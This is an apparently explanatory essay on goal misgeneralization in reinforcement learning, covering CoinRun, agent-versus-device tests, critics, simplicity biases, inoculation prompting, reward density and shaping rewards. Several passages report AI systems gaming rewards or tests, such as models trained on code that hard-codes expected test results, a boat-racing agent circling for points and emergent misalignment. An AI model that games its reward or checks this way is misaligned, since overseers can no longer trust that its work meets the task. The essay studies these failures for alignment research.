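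Goal misgeneralization also requires the agent to have learned the task. The video model doesn't count, because it still failed almost all its FlowFree puzzles after training and so had hardly found the reward, let alone a proxy that earns it in full. An agent that loses its skill in new levels, like the one with its view upside down, doesn't count either. Langosco and colleagues therefore list varied training levels as a precondition, since an agent that has only memorized its moves has no general skill to use toward the wrong goal.

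### Two tests for attributing a goal

To tell whether a failing agent is pursuing the wrong goal or has lost its competence, we need a standard for when its behaviour still counts as pursuing a goal. Langosco and colleagues take theirs from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018). That paper builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's observation that we can predict some systems well by treating them as rational agents with beliefs and desires, and others better through their mechanics.

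Orseau and colleagues turned this into a calculation. A *device* is a rule that maps inputs directly to outputs, such as "if there is a wall ahead, turn left". An *agent* is a system that we describe by what it optimizes. For an observed path $\tau$, the calculation compares how probable the path is under each description, averaged over many candidate goals $R$ or device rules $d$:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

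The weights $\eta$ measure how plausible each candidate was before anyone saw the path. Langosco and colleagues define a policy as showing goal misgeneralization if, in the new environment, it earns low reward and $p_{\text{agt}}$ is on average larger than $p_{\text{dev}}$.

They tested this on a small grid, with every accessible square as a candidate goal. In one case, the policy kept going to the goal's old location after the goal had moved, and the calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that it was an agent. In another, the policy had memorized a single route and got stuck when it started from a different square, and the probability was about 0.07. The test separated the two failures correctly, though the grid was small and the list of possible goals was obvious.

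Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments and that it is hard to say in advance how plausible each goal is. The diagnosis of the coin agent therefore rests on watching it and on tests such as the passable wall, not on these formulas.

The test also needs an assumption about how a goal produces behaviour, written $p(\tau \mid R)$. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, stress that inferences about an agent's reward can go wrong when this assumption is wrong. Learning the assumption from the same behaviour does not easily solve the problem, because several poor combinations of goal and assumption will also explain that behaviour. For example, an observer who assumed that the maze-solving mouse planned perfectly would have to invent a strange goal to explain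 why it responded to its straight-line distance from the cheese.

Shah and colleagues' definition avoids these calculations and applies to any learning system, not only reinforcement learning. It requires that the model's behaviour in the new setting is inconsistent with the intended goal but consistent with some other goal. The model must also be *capable* of the intended task there, meaning that getting it to do the task well would take little further training or prompting compared with learning the task from scratch.

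The capability requirement excludes some cases from goal misgeneralization. In the yellow-gem mazes where shrinking the picture had removed the red line, no further training could teach the agent to find the line, so going to the gem does not count. Langosco and colleagues' definition has no such requirement. The coin agent probably meets the requirement. Its features may not represent the coin, but it can already run and jump, so it should need less training than a new network. How little training counts as "a small amount" is a matter of judgement, and Shah and colleagues call their account of capability provisional.

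Shah and colleagues' phrase "consistent with some other goal" would be too easy to satisfy if any goal counted. An agent stuck in a corner, for example, is consistent with the goal of being stuck there. They therefore look for a non-trivial task that the agent does almost as well as possible. The comparison with devices excludes trivial goals for a different reason, which is that a goal that merely restates the behaviour predicts it no better than a simple rule would.

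### Habits instead of goals

A trained network may have no goal at all. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that in methods like the one that trained the coin agent, reward is a signal the algorithm uses to strengthen whatever computations it credits for the result, not an object that the policy receives and learns to want. If someone presses a reward button each time a robot puts trash in a bin, this strengthens the robot's routines for recognizing and picking up trash, but it doesn't guarantee that the robot will come to care about the button.

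Part of this argument restates underdetermination. If an agent gets reward only for reaching one object, and that object is the only red thing around, then selecting for reward also selects equally strongly for reaching red things. Turner concludes that selection alone gives no reason to expect one of these outcomes over another.

One could go further than Turner and argue that the coin agent has only the habits of pressing right and jumping when something is in the way. The question of which goal it learned would then have no answer.

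But neither definition of goal misgeneralization depends on what happens inside the network. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the policy network in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game go. The network can play at a high level by responding to the current position without looking ahead, so in that sense it consists entirely of habits. Yet a mechanical description would be a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at go" is short and predicts its play well. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "turn on the heating below 20 degrees" and "keep the room near 20 degrees" are equally simple.

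The coin agent seems closer to the thermostat than to AlphaGo. The rule about pressing right and jumping is nearly as short as "it wants to get to the right", and both predict that the agent will run past a moved coin. Their predictions would differ in a level where the agent has to go a long way left before it can reach the right end. If the agent found this route, it would be hard to describe it as pressing right out of habit. Until someone runs such a test, calling "move right" the agent's goal is a convenient summary that doesn't justify predicting how the agent would get around a new kind of obstacle.

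Underdetermination is a problem even for someone who rejects all talk of goals. Shah and colleagues describe a general version in terms of functions alone. Two settings of a network's weights can both score well on the training data but produce different outputs on new inputs. Which one training produces depends on the built-in tendencies of the network and the training algorithm, and on chance factors such as the random starting weights.

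## Which of the fitting goals an agent learns

When several goals fit the training rewards equally well, Langosco and colleagues expect the learner to favour proxy goals for two reasons. A proxy may depend on features that are simpler than those the intended goal needs, or easier for the network to learn. It may also be denser, meaning that the agent achieves it more often along the way. They compare this to evolution, which selects for leaving descendants but produced people who care mostly about more immediate things, such as food and love.

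The two tendencies have different implications for reward design. If an agent learns a proxy because the proxy is simple, adding step rewards doesn't remove the cause. If it learns the proxy because the intended goal is so rarely rewarded, sparse rewards are part of the problem.

### Rewards that pay more often than the true one

Langosco and colleagues base the second tendency on *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010). The paper separates the score used to judge an agent's whole life from the reward the agent learns from, and searches for the reward that leads to the highest score.

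In one experiment, the agent looked for worms in three short corridors. A worm lay at the end of one corridor, and whenever the agent ate it, a new one appeared at the end of one of the other two. The agent could detect a worm only when they were on the same square. Its score was the number of worms it ate in 10,000 steps, averaged here over 200 runs.

| What the agent was rewarded for | Worms eaten |
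|---|---|
| Eating worms | 1.1 |
| Nothing (it moved at random) | 60.5 |
| Mostly actions it had not taken recently, plus a little for eating | 408.7 |

The agent rewarded only for eating did far worse than one that moved at random. Its planning model used only the current observation, which didn't contain everything relevant, so the agent expected food where it had eaten before, and it got stuck. A reward for doing something new kept it moving between the corridors.

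In a second experiment, the food was in two boxes that the agent had to open. The best of 54,000 reward functions favoured opening boxes as well as eating. But some of the others made the agent keep both boxes open even more of the time and neglect to eat.

These results show that a limited learner can do better on the true score when it learns from a different reward, but not that an agent will adopt a denser goal by itself. Singh and colleagues chose the rewards from outside, much as evolution built a liking for food into animals, and no agent replaced the reward it was given. For the same thing to happen within a single training run, something in the training process, such as a critic, has to turn a rare reward into a frequent one.

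### How a critic spreads one reward over many steps

Suppose an agent gets 10 for touching a coin and nothing else, with a discount factor of 0.99. The critic's estimate $V(s)$ of the return still to come starts at zero for every state. After each move from state $s$ to state $s'$, a typical algorithm computes

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

Here $\delta$ is the reward just received, plus the discounted estimate for the new state, minus the estimate for the old one. A positive $\delta$ raises $V(s)$ and makes the action more likely, while a negative $\delta$ does the opposite.

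The first time the agent touches the coin, $\delta$ is 10 for the last move and zero for all the moves before it. Over several episodes, the critic raises its estimate for the state just before the coin toward 10. A move into that state then gives a $\delta$ of up to 9.9, although the agent has received no reward yet. This raises the estimate for the state before it, and so on back through the level.

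Once the critic's estimates settle, a state $k$ steps before the final move is worth $10 \times 0.99^k$, or about 9.0 at 10 steps and 6.1 at 50. The game still gives a reward only once per level, but the algorithm can now use these estimates to score every move. At 50 steps out, a step toward the coin gives a $\delta$ of zero, because the critic's estimate already accounts for it, while standing still gives −0.06 and stepping back gives −0.12.

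Singh and colleagues compare such estimates to *secondary rewards* in animals, things that become rewarding because they predict food or some other basic reward. These gradually stop being rewarding if the basic reward stops following them, but in the coin agent's training levels, the reward always followed the end wall.

The critic in these games is a network that receives an image but no count of the remaining steps, so it must rely on something in the image that indicates how close the reward is. It can come to assign a value of 6 or 9 to any such feature, and the algorithm then reinforces moves toward that feature many times for each coin the agent touches. Langosco and colleagues suggest that their key-collecting agent learned its proxy partly because keys are less sparse than opened chests. A critic would explain how the agent came to value keys, which earned no reward, since holding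 a key predicts opening a chest.

The best argument that sparse rewards themselves encourage proxies is that a longer wait for the reward makes the training signal depend more on the critic's estimates and gives misleading features more chances to affect those estimates.

To test the argument, suppose the designer supplies the step rewards. The agent also gets 0.2 for each step closer to the coin and loses 0.2 for each step away. The table gives $\delta$ for three moves made 50 steps out, after the critic's estimates have settled.

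| Move | Coin reward only | With step rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Toward the coin | 0 | 0 |
| Standing still | −0.06 | −0.14 |
| Away from the coin | −0.12 | −0.28 |

The step rewards do change what the critic learns. Its estimate is now about 14 at 50 steps from the coin and falls to about 10 next to it, because by then the agent has collected most of the step rewards. The end wall would no longer mark the most valuable part of the level, so this critic might not assign it such a high value.

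For the policy, however, the step rewards only strengthen the signal. If the coin is always at the end, a step toward it is also a step toward the wall and, on a straight path, a step to the right, so the designer's rewards reinforce all three goals equally. The critic still has to estimate from the image how many step rewards remain, and it can use the wall for that.

The CoinRun policy ran straight through the wall that its critic valued, which is another reason to doubt that the critic's proxy explains the policy's. A critic can make a proxy easier to learn, but in experiments with a simpler training method, agents also learned proxies without a critic.

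### Why simple goals may come first

The forum post *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* argues for the first tendency by counting parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. A simple goal presumably requires training to fix fewer parameters, so more of the possible networks pursue it. With three parameters, fixing one leaves a surface of possible networks, while fixing two leaves only a line, which a search is less likely to find. "Go to the end of the level" should require fixing fewer parameters than "pick up the coin and go to the end".

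The post presents this as a guess and includes no new experiments. One commenter suggested that the order in which an agent learns things may matter more than how many networks fit each goal. In the post's own example of this, an agent was rewarded for chopping trees, which grow back faster when more are left standing. It first chopped them indiscriminately and only later learned to stop when few remained.

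Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, turn the idea into a theory that covers both the count and the order. They study an idealized learner that spreads its belief over all possible settings of the network's weights and updates it after each episode. After $n$ episodes, this learner favours the kind of policy with the lowest value of

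$$F = nG + \lambda \log n$$

Here $G$ is the *regret*, which is how far the policy's average return falls short of the best possible. $\lambda$ measures complexity, roughly how precisely the weights must be set for the network to keep performing as it does. The regret term grows in proportion to $n$, while the complexity term grows only with the logarithm of $n$. A simple policy with a lower return can therefore be favored when $n$ is small, then lose out to a more complex one as $n$ grows. Elliott and colleagues predicted that ordinary training would show the same pattern, moving in sudden jumps from simple policies to complex ones.

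They tested this with a mouse on an open 11×11 grid. The mouse got a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese and nothing otherwise. In the main runs, the cheese was in the top left corner in 40% of episodes and on a random square in the rest. Training used the basic algorithm, without a critic.

The typical run went through three phases, with long plateaus between rapid changes:

| Phase | What the mouse does | Average complexity estimate |
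|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is | 28 |
| 2 | Heads for the top left corner, passing through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 |
| 3 | Takes a shortest path to the cheese | 329 |

The averages come from 25 runs. The runs varied a good deal within the later phases, with standard deviations of 47 and 85, but the order matched the prediction. If training had stopped in the second phase, the mouse would have looked like a case of goal misgeneralization.

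This experiment separates the two proposed tendencies better than CoinRun does. The mouse can reach the corner only once per episode, just like the cheese, so the corner goal is no denser than the intended one. It also earned less reward, because over half of the training episodes placed the cheese at random. The mouse still learned the corner goal first. An agent can therefore learn a proxy without a critic and without the proxy being denser than the intended goal, and simplicity is the more plausible explanation.

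The theory also suggests how long such a proxy might last. The second and third phases differ in complexity by about 203. If the corner policy's average return fell short by 0.1, the formula would favour the cheese policy after about 20,000 episodes. If it fell short by only 0.01, as might happen if the cheese were rarely away from the corner, this would take about 250,000 episodes. These figures are only illustrative, because the exact relation between the idealized learner and ordinary training is unknown. But they show why a simple proxy may last a long time when few levels distinguish it from the intended goal.

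Simplicity alone does not make an agent learn the proxy, however. No corner phase appeared when the cheese was always placed at random. With random placement in 60% or 70% of episodes and a discount factor of 0.99, every run also skipped the corner phase, going straight from the first phase to the third. The complexity estimates come from networks that had already learned these policies, so a designer can't use them to predict the proxy in a new game. It can also be hard for people to guess what is simple for a network, as with the agents that found yellow objects through only one of the image's colour grids.

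A follow-up by the same group, *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities* (2026), looked for what leads the mouse to give up the corner policy. It found a few starting positions that already had an unusually strong influence on the network in the first phase. In these, the cheese was next to the corner and the mouse started along the adjoining wall, so a mouse heading for the corner would end up one square from the cheese. Presumably a single stray step from there could earn a reward that the corner policy would miss.

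Only about 20 of the 14,520 positions are near misses of this kind, and they make up less than 0.1% of training episodes. Yet removing them lowered the share of runs that reached the third phase by the end of training from 91.4% to 67.0%, while removing the mirror-image positions at the opposite corner lowered it only to 89.0%.

The researchers also tested whether part of the corner policy survives in a mouse that now goes for the cheese. Early in the third phase, the networks seemed to distinguish starts where heading for the corner would have worked from starts where it would not. This difference faded on several measures as training continued, although the behaviour barely changed. When the researchers altered the network's internal activity to push the mouse off course, runs that had skipped the corner phase showed a larger difference between directions than runs that had gone through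 it. We would expect the opposite if part of the corner policy had survived.

### How instructions during training change what a model learns

A language model starts training with many abilities that a game agent with random starting weights lacks, including the ability to follow instructions. This gives designers another way to influence which of several fitting rules the model learns. In *inoculation prompting*, designers instruct the model in the training prompts to produce the unwanted behaviour, then remove the instruction when the model is in use.

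In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on maths questions whose answers were all in Spanish and all in capital letters. With no added instruction, the model learned both habits and applied them to other kinds of question. When the same answers were paired with prompts that included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, still often in capitals. When the prompts instead told it to use capitals, it later answered in Spanish in ordinary letters.

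Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction already makes Spanish answers likely, so training does little to change the model's general habits, and the model learns to use Spanish only when something in the prompt calls for it. To test this, they first taught a smaller model that an assistant called Bob speaks Spanish. After that, the instruction "You are Bob." worked about as well as asking for Spanish directly. The effect was weaker in the same test with an assistant called Alice, who wrote in capitals, so the explanation is probably incomplete.

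The method also works on a broader problem. Models trained on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, sometimes become hostile or harmful in unrelated conversations, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. Tan and colleagues found that one instruction, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", greatly reduced emergent misalignment in models trained on three different datasets, though the models still learned the narrow habits.

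In a separate paper with the same main title, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment that closely resembles CoinRun. They trained a model to predict the scores of restaurant reviews, using only data in which reviews that mentioned ambiance scored 3 or 4 and all others scored 0 to 2. The model could do well by judging the review or by checking whether it mentioned ambiance. The test data reversed the pattern. A model trained with no added instruction lost accuracy, but telling the model during training that ambiance reviews score higher recovered most of the loss. Instructions that named the wrong pattern, such as one about shoe size, did much worse.

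They also trained a model only on programming answers that passed the visible test by hard-coding the expected result. When the training prompts asked for such code, the model later cheated less and wrote more correct solutions. With two of the four instructions they tried, it did better than before training, probably because the bad answers still taught it correct syntax and how to follow the format.

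Both papers trained models to imitate complete answers instead of using rewards. The models therefore received feedback on every word, which is about as dense as feedback can be, but the answers still didn't determine when the habits should apply. The experiments are good evidence that context affects which rule a model learns, but only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning, where the model produces its own answers and their quality changes as it learns.

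The evidence from reinforcement learning is mixed. Tan and colleagues report that Azarbal and colleagues reduced specification gaming with a related method that uses different prompts to generate answers and to train on them. But *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that Wong and colleagues found only partial protection against reward exploits.

Choosing the instruction is also difficult. The designer has to know the unwanted behaviour in advance, and small changes in wording can matter. In one of Wichers and colleagues' experiments, which aimed to stop a model from agreeing with wrong answers, changing "Behave as if" to "Respond as if" made the instruction much less effective. They found that instructions work better if they bring out the unwanted behaviour before training, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four cases. In a fifth case, none of the instructions brought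 it out, so this measure could not guide the choice. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports the same difficulty with emergent misalignment, where the instructions often failed to produce the bad behaviour, possibly because the untrained model refused.

Some of the benefit may come from training with any fixed prompt, regardless of its meaning, because the model can tie what it learns to that prompt and behave differently without it. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* cites work by Riché and Warncke for this explanation. It can't account for the whole benefit, because unrelated instructions did much worse in Wichers and colleagues' experiments.

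The model can also still produce the unwanted behaviour. Tan and colleagues could bring it back fairly easily with other prompts, and *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* cites a finding that statements worded like the training instruction can trigger it even when they mean the opposite. To reduce the range of prompts that trigger it, *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) adds examples of good behaviour to the training data. Some have neutral prompts and others have prompts that negate the instruction, so the model has to learn which wording calls for the unwanted behaviour.

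## Whether more frequent rewards tell goals apart

Simplicity, a critic or the wording of a prompt can influence which goal an agent learns, but only because several goals fit the training rewards. A designer might hope to rule out some of these goals by rewarding the agent more often. On the forum page *How hard was it to find the examples of goal misgeneralization*, one commenter suggested that the known examples share "much less dense feedback from anything approaching a true objective". If sparse feedback causes goal misgeneralization, denser feedback should reduce it.

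### Counting bits

Information theory gives one way to make this hope precise:

1. A success signal carries at most one bit of information per episode.
2. Singling out one goal among many takes more than one bit.
3. Step rewards carry more bits per episode than a success signal does.
4. Step rewards therefore identify the intended goal better.

A *bit* is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If an agent succeeds with probability $p$, then finding out whether it succeeded gives, on average,

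$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Pass-Rate Control*, use this formula to find the success rate at which training is most informative. The maximum is 1 bit, when the agent succeeds half the time. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time gets only about 0.08 bits per episode, because the result is rarely a surprise. Choosing among 1,000 equally likely goals takes $\log_2 1000$, or about 10 bits.

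Step rewards can carry more information than a single success signal because there are more of them and each can take more than two values. According to *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), even a single graded reward, stored as a 32-bit number, could in theory carry up to 32 bits, though a model could probably use only a few of those bits.

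These limits affect how fast an agent learns. Zhu and colleagues trained language models on software tasks, giving them eight attempts at each. They restarted the model partway through a successful attempt when most attempts at a task had failed, and partway through a failed one when most had succeeded. This moved success rates closer to one half, and a 14-billion-parameter model matched the best score of ordinary training in 66 hours instead of 133.

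Training adds up information over many episodes, so a shortage of bits can't explain why an agent learns the wrong goal. Ten episodes could supply the 10 bits at a success rate of one half, and a little over 120 could do so at 99%. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* describes a maths training run with 10,000 problems and 32 attempts at each, which allows for up to 320,000 bits. The coin agent trained for 200 million steps, or at least 200,000 episodes if none lasted longer than 1,000 steps. Even at 0.08 bits per episode, that allows for 16,000 bits, yet the agent still went to the end of the level instead of the coin.

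The problem is what the bits are about. A success signal carries information about whether the episode succeeded, which may have nothing to do with which goal the designer meant. Suppose we have watched a whole episode $\tau$ and want to use its reward $R$ to work out which of several candidate goals $G$ the designer had in mind. Each candidate assigns a definite reward to the episode, so the information we gain about the goal is

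$$I(G; R \mid \tau) = H(R \mid \tau)$$

The right-hand side is our remaining uncertainty about the reward once we know everything that happened in the episode. If all the candidates assign the episode the same reward, that uncertainty is zero and the reward gives no information about the goal, however unsure we were beforehand that the agent would succeed. $R$ can also be a list of 500 step rewards, and if all the candidates assign the same list, it still gives zero bits about the goal.

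A success signal can also narrow down the goal considerably. If an episode would count as a success under half of 1,000 candidate goals, its success signal eliminates 500 of them. Ten such episodes, each splitting the remaining candidates evenly, would leave about one.

Writers who count bits to compare training methods make a similar point. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative warns that its figures are only upper limits, and that the value of information depends on what it is about. The essay *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) speculates that language models improve so quickly from success signals alone because the few bits in those signals are all about the task, whereas training to predict every word supplies far more bits, mostly about things that don't affect success.

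Step rewards carry more information overall, but they help tell goals apart only if they carry more information about the goal. Whether they do depends on the training levels.

### Four ways to train on the same grid

A hypothetical level is a grid 11 squares wide and three high. The agent starts in the bottom left square, and the bottom right square is the end of the level. The coin is either on the end square or on a ledge five squares to the right of the start and two squares up. An episode stops when the agent touches the coin or reaches the end.

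Under the sparse reward, the agent gets 10 for reaching its target and nothing else. Under the dense reward, it also gets 1 for each step closer to the target and loses 1 for each step away. The table shows the total reward an agent gets by running straight along the bottom row to the end, for each of two possible designer's targets, the coin and the end.

| Training level and reward | If the target is the coin | If the target is the end |
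|---|---|---|
| Coin at the end, sparse | 10 | 10 |
| Coin at the end, dense | 20 | 20 |
| Coin on the ledge, sparse | 0 | 10 |
| Coin on the ledge, dense | 0 | 20 |

When the coin is at the end, the distance to the coin equals the distance to the end. The dense reward doubles the total for both targets, and both give the same reward at every step of every possible walk. If one designer rewarded progress toward the coin and another rewarded progress toward the end, their training runs would be identical given the same random seed, and they would get the same agent even though they wanted different things.

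The same problem arises with step rewards other than distance. If the coin is always beside the end wall in training, we can take any reward formula that uses the coin's position and replace "the coin" with "the spot beside the wall", and every reward in training stays the same. This is true however elaborate the formula is and however often it gives a reward.

Even the sparse reward distinguishes the two targets when the coin is on the ledge. An agent that runs to the end earns a reward of 10 if the designer meant the end, but nothing if the designer meant the coin.

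The dense reward helps the agent respond to this difference. For the first five steps along the bottom row, the agent gets the same rewards whichever target the designer meant. On the sixth step, it passes the ledge and gains 1 if the target is the end but loses 1 if the target is the coin, so the penalty comes as soon as the agent makes the mistake. With the sparse reward, the agent finds out only that the episode earned nothing, and it has to reach the ledge by chance before it gets any sign of what would have worked.

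The dense reward changes the incentive to fetch the coin only slightly, relative to the best possible score. Suppose the coin is on the ledge in one training level out of five. With the sparse reward, an agent that always runs to the end averages 8, while one that always fetches the coin averages 10. With the dense reward, the averages are 16 and 19.4. The gap grows from 2 to 3.4, but falls from 20% to about 18% of the best possible score.

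Even when the coin never moves, step rewards add some evidence against the goal "move right", because a needless step upward lowers the reward by 1. This evidence disappears once the agent plays well, as does the evidence from failed episodes.

A proxy goal can survive training when few levels distinguish it from the intended goal, for example when the coin is moved in only one level out of a hundred. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* proves this for any reward that depends on the current state, the action and the next state, which includes both dense and sparse rewards. The result depends on the share of levels that distinguish the two goals, not on how often the agent receives reward.

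Actual CoinRun agents behave as the ledge example suggests. When Langosco and colleagues kept the same terminal reward but placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agents missed it much less often in the test.

### Goals that differ along the way

More frequent rewards can help tell two goals apart when they lead to the same destination but differ on how to get there. For example, the coin could be back at the end of the grid, with a vase in the middle of the bottom row. The agent can run through the vase and break it, or go around it through the row above, which takes two extra steps. One designer wants only the coin, while another also wants the vase unbroken.

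| Reward | Runs through the vase | Goes around it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 for the coin | 10 | 10 |
| 10 for the coin, plus or minus 1 for each step closer or further | 20 | 20 |
| 10 for the coin, minus 3 for breaking the vase | 7 | 10 |

The success signal can't distinguish these two goals because it doesn't depend on the route. The reward for getting closer arrives at every step, but it can't distinguish them either, because going around the vase involves one step away from the coin and one step back toward it, and the rewards for those steps cancel out. Only the penalty for breaking the vase distinguishes the goals, and it arrives at most once per episode.

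The penalty doesn't have to come when the vase breaks. The designer could check the grid at the end and subtract 3 if there is a broken vase, and the totals would be the same. Either way, the reward depends on what happened along the way, which is what matters. An immediate penalty is easier to learn from, because the algorithm can link it to the step that caused it rather than to the whole episode.

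The best reason to expect step rewards to help is that they let a designer reward or punish behavior that leaves no trace in the final result, which a plain success signal can't do. The blog post *bits per sample* suggests, as a guess, that training language models on whether their final answers are right may fail to separate a general problem-solving procedure from a habit of matching each problem to a familiar pattern, since both can reach the same answer. This concern is the usual reason for grading a model's steps as well as its final answers.

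Scoring the agent's route also leaves its goal undetermined. If every vase in training is blue, an agent earns the same reward whether its goal is "don't break vases" or "keep off blue things". To tell the two goals apart, the designer needs a vase of another colour or a blue object that is safe to step on.

Rewarding an agent along a route may also make it depend on that route. *Exploring Exploration* (2020) describes an experiment in which children and artificial agents look for a goal in a maze, some with a trail of small rewards leading to it. The researchers predicted that those who had followed the trail would find the goal faster at first, but would take longer than the others once something blocked the best route. Some of the artificial agents, they expected, might not find it at all.

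### Frequent, correct rewards and the wrong goal

The forum commenter's suggestion doesn't fit all the known examples. In Keys and Chests, the agent received a reward for every chest it opened but still went after spare keys. Shah and colleagues describe other cases in which the reward was correct and arrived throughout the episode.

One example is Monster Gridworld, a 14×14 grid that starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters that chase the agent. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each apple and loses 1 whenever a monster catches it without a shield. If it has a shield, the collision destroys both the shield and the monster. Shields earn no reward. The best policy is to focus on collecting shields while monsters remain, and apples once the monsters are gone.

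Shah and colleagues trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps, then tested them all on 200-step episodes. Some monsters almost always remain during the first 25 steps, but later a trained agent has often destroyed them all. The agents trained on 25-step episodes therefore rarely saw a grid without monsters. In the test, they kept collecting shields when there were no monsters left to defend against, and they collected fewer apples than the agents trained on 200 steps. The agents trained on 100 steps behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200.

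The reward function was the same in all three groups, and it could pay out at any step. The forum post *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* lists five goals one might attribute to the agent. Training rules out two of them: an agent that collects only apples falls prey to the monsters, and one that collects only shields earns nothing. The other three might all do about equally well in 25 steps:

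- collect shields and apples;
- collect shields while there are monsters, and collect apples;
- collect exactly five shields, then apples.

A grid without monsters separates these goals, because an agent that collects a useless shield there loses time it could have spent collecting an apple. Adding more apples and monster attacks to the same short episodes would not separate them.

However, the agents trained on 25 steps did not always prefer shields to apples, and their behaviour lay somewhere between that extreme and the intended goal. The example was also built to show the effect. Rohin Shah recalls, in a forum answer that appears in *All of Maximilian Kaufmann's Comments + Replies*, that the team knew from the start what mechanism it wanted to show and had to adjust the set-up quite a bit to get clean results. Monster Gridworld therefore shows that frequent, correct rewards can leave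 the goal undetermined, but not how often this happens.

The agent that followed a misleading bot from sphere to sphere needed no such adjustment, according to Shah. Another team had already trained it for a different purpose. The correct order for visiting the five spheres changes from episode to episode, and the agent gets a reward for each correct sphere and a penalty for each wrong one. Its input includes its latest reward, so it can use a penalty as a clue within the episode.

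In training, the agent's partner bot always knew the right order but could vanish partway through. The agent got no reward for following the bot, but it learned to do so and to remember the order after the bot had gone. When paired with a misleading bot, the agent scored far worse than a policy that moved at random.

The rewards and penalties in this task can give the agent enough information to work out the correct order of the five spheres, which takes up to about 7 bits because there are 120 possible orders. But in training they gave no information about whether to trust a partner that leads the agent into penalties, because the partner was always right. Whenever the partner was there, following it and visiting the spheres in the right order meant taking the same path.

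The agent was no longer training when it received the penalties in the test. With more training alongside the misleading bot, frequent penalties might well correct it quickly, but that training would include the situation missing from the original training. The test still shows that an agent can receive a steady stream of correct feedback as input and fail to act on it if training never required it to.

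In a third case, the tree-chopping agent learned the intended behaviour when its rewards were rarest. While the agent was still clumsy, chopping faster was always better, so its frequent rewards fitted both "chop sustainably" and "chop as fast as possible". Once it became skilled, it cleared almost all the trees, which created the situation in which the two goals differ. With no trees standing, the chance that a new one would grow was one in a million per step, so the agent's reward stayed close to zero for a long time before it learned restraint.

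### An experiment that is still missing

None of these cases compares dense and sparse rewards directly. A literature search found no experiment that changes only how often reward arrives, on the same training levels, and measures which goal the agent learns.

Some studies have part of what such an experiment would need. Brown and Young measured the goals of agents from over 100 different training histories, but all the agents had the same reward scheme. Others vary reward density but measure only performance. *SA-VLA* (2026) compares sparse and dense rewards for models that control robots from images and instructions, and tests the models on changed spatial layouts. The dense rewards led to faster and smoother learning. In *From Sparse to Dense* (2025), agents that switched from sparse to dense rewards during training reached the goal in fewer steps than agents with other reward schemes,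 including when the goal was in a place they had not trained on. These results are good evidence that reward density and timing affect how well agents perform in new situations. But when an agent performs poorly, neither study shows whether it lost skill or pursued the wrong goal.

*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) comes closest to testing whether more frequent rewards tell goals apart. The researchers trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, using only rewards, and checked which decision rule each one had learned. When the reward covered only the immediate gain from each step, the models learned a rule that looks one step ahead. When the researchers also credited each step for its later consequences, the models moved toward a rule that plans over the whole task. This shows that the content of a dense reward can change what a model learns. The researchers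 also tested a dense reward that leaves the best policies for the final outcome unchanged, which comes close to varying density alone. But they compared decision rules for the same task, not goals that lead to the same behavior in training and different behavior later.

The coin game would be a good place to run the missing experiment. One group of agents would train on the standard levels with the coin reward alone, and another on the same levels with added rewards for getting closer to the coin. Once both groups succeeded equally often, the researchers would move the coin. The training rewards could not have favoured the coin over the spot beside the wall in either group. If the groups still differed in how often they went for the coin, the difference would have to come from how the denser rewards affected the learning process, for example by changing what the critic learned to assign high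 value.

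## What shaping rewards can add, and how agents exploit them

Rewards for getting closer to the coin are *shaping rewards*, which a designer adds to the task's own reward to guide learning. They can also change which behaviour earns the most reward.

Suppose the coin is 20 steps away, and touching it gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Each step closer adds 0.1, and stepping back has no penalty. Walking straight to the coin earns 20 × 0.1 + 1 = 3. An agent that steps forward and back until the episode times out after 1,000 steps takes 500 steps forward and earns 50. An agent that could keep track of time would do best to pace for 980 steps and then walk to the coin, for a total of 52. It would succeed in every episode, so the pacing would not show up in its success rate.

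Pacing is a *reward exploit*, meaning behaviour that collects reward through a flaw in the reward function without doing the task. Discounting shrinks the gain from pacing but may not remove it. At a discount factor of 0.99, pacing is worth about 5.0 and walking straight about 2.6. At 0.9, pacing is worth about 0.5 and walking straight about 1.0, so of these two settings, the reward function is exploitable only at 0.99.

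Real agents have found exploits like this. Klassen's 2016 lecture *Policy invariance under reward transformations* quotes Randløv and Alstrøm, who in 1998 trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding toward the goal but did not punish it for riding away, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players score by hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet scored on average 20% more than human players. DeepMind (2020) calls the points for targets a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy. But the points were the game's own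 score, which OpenAI had assumed would reflect finishing the race, so they replaced the task reward rather than adding to it.

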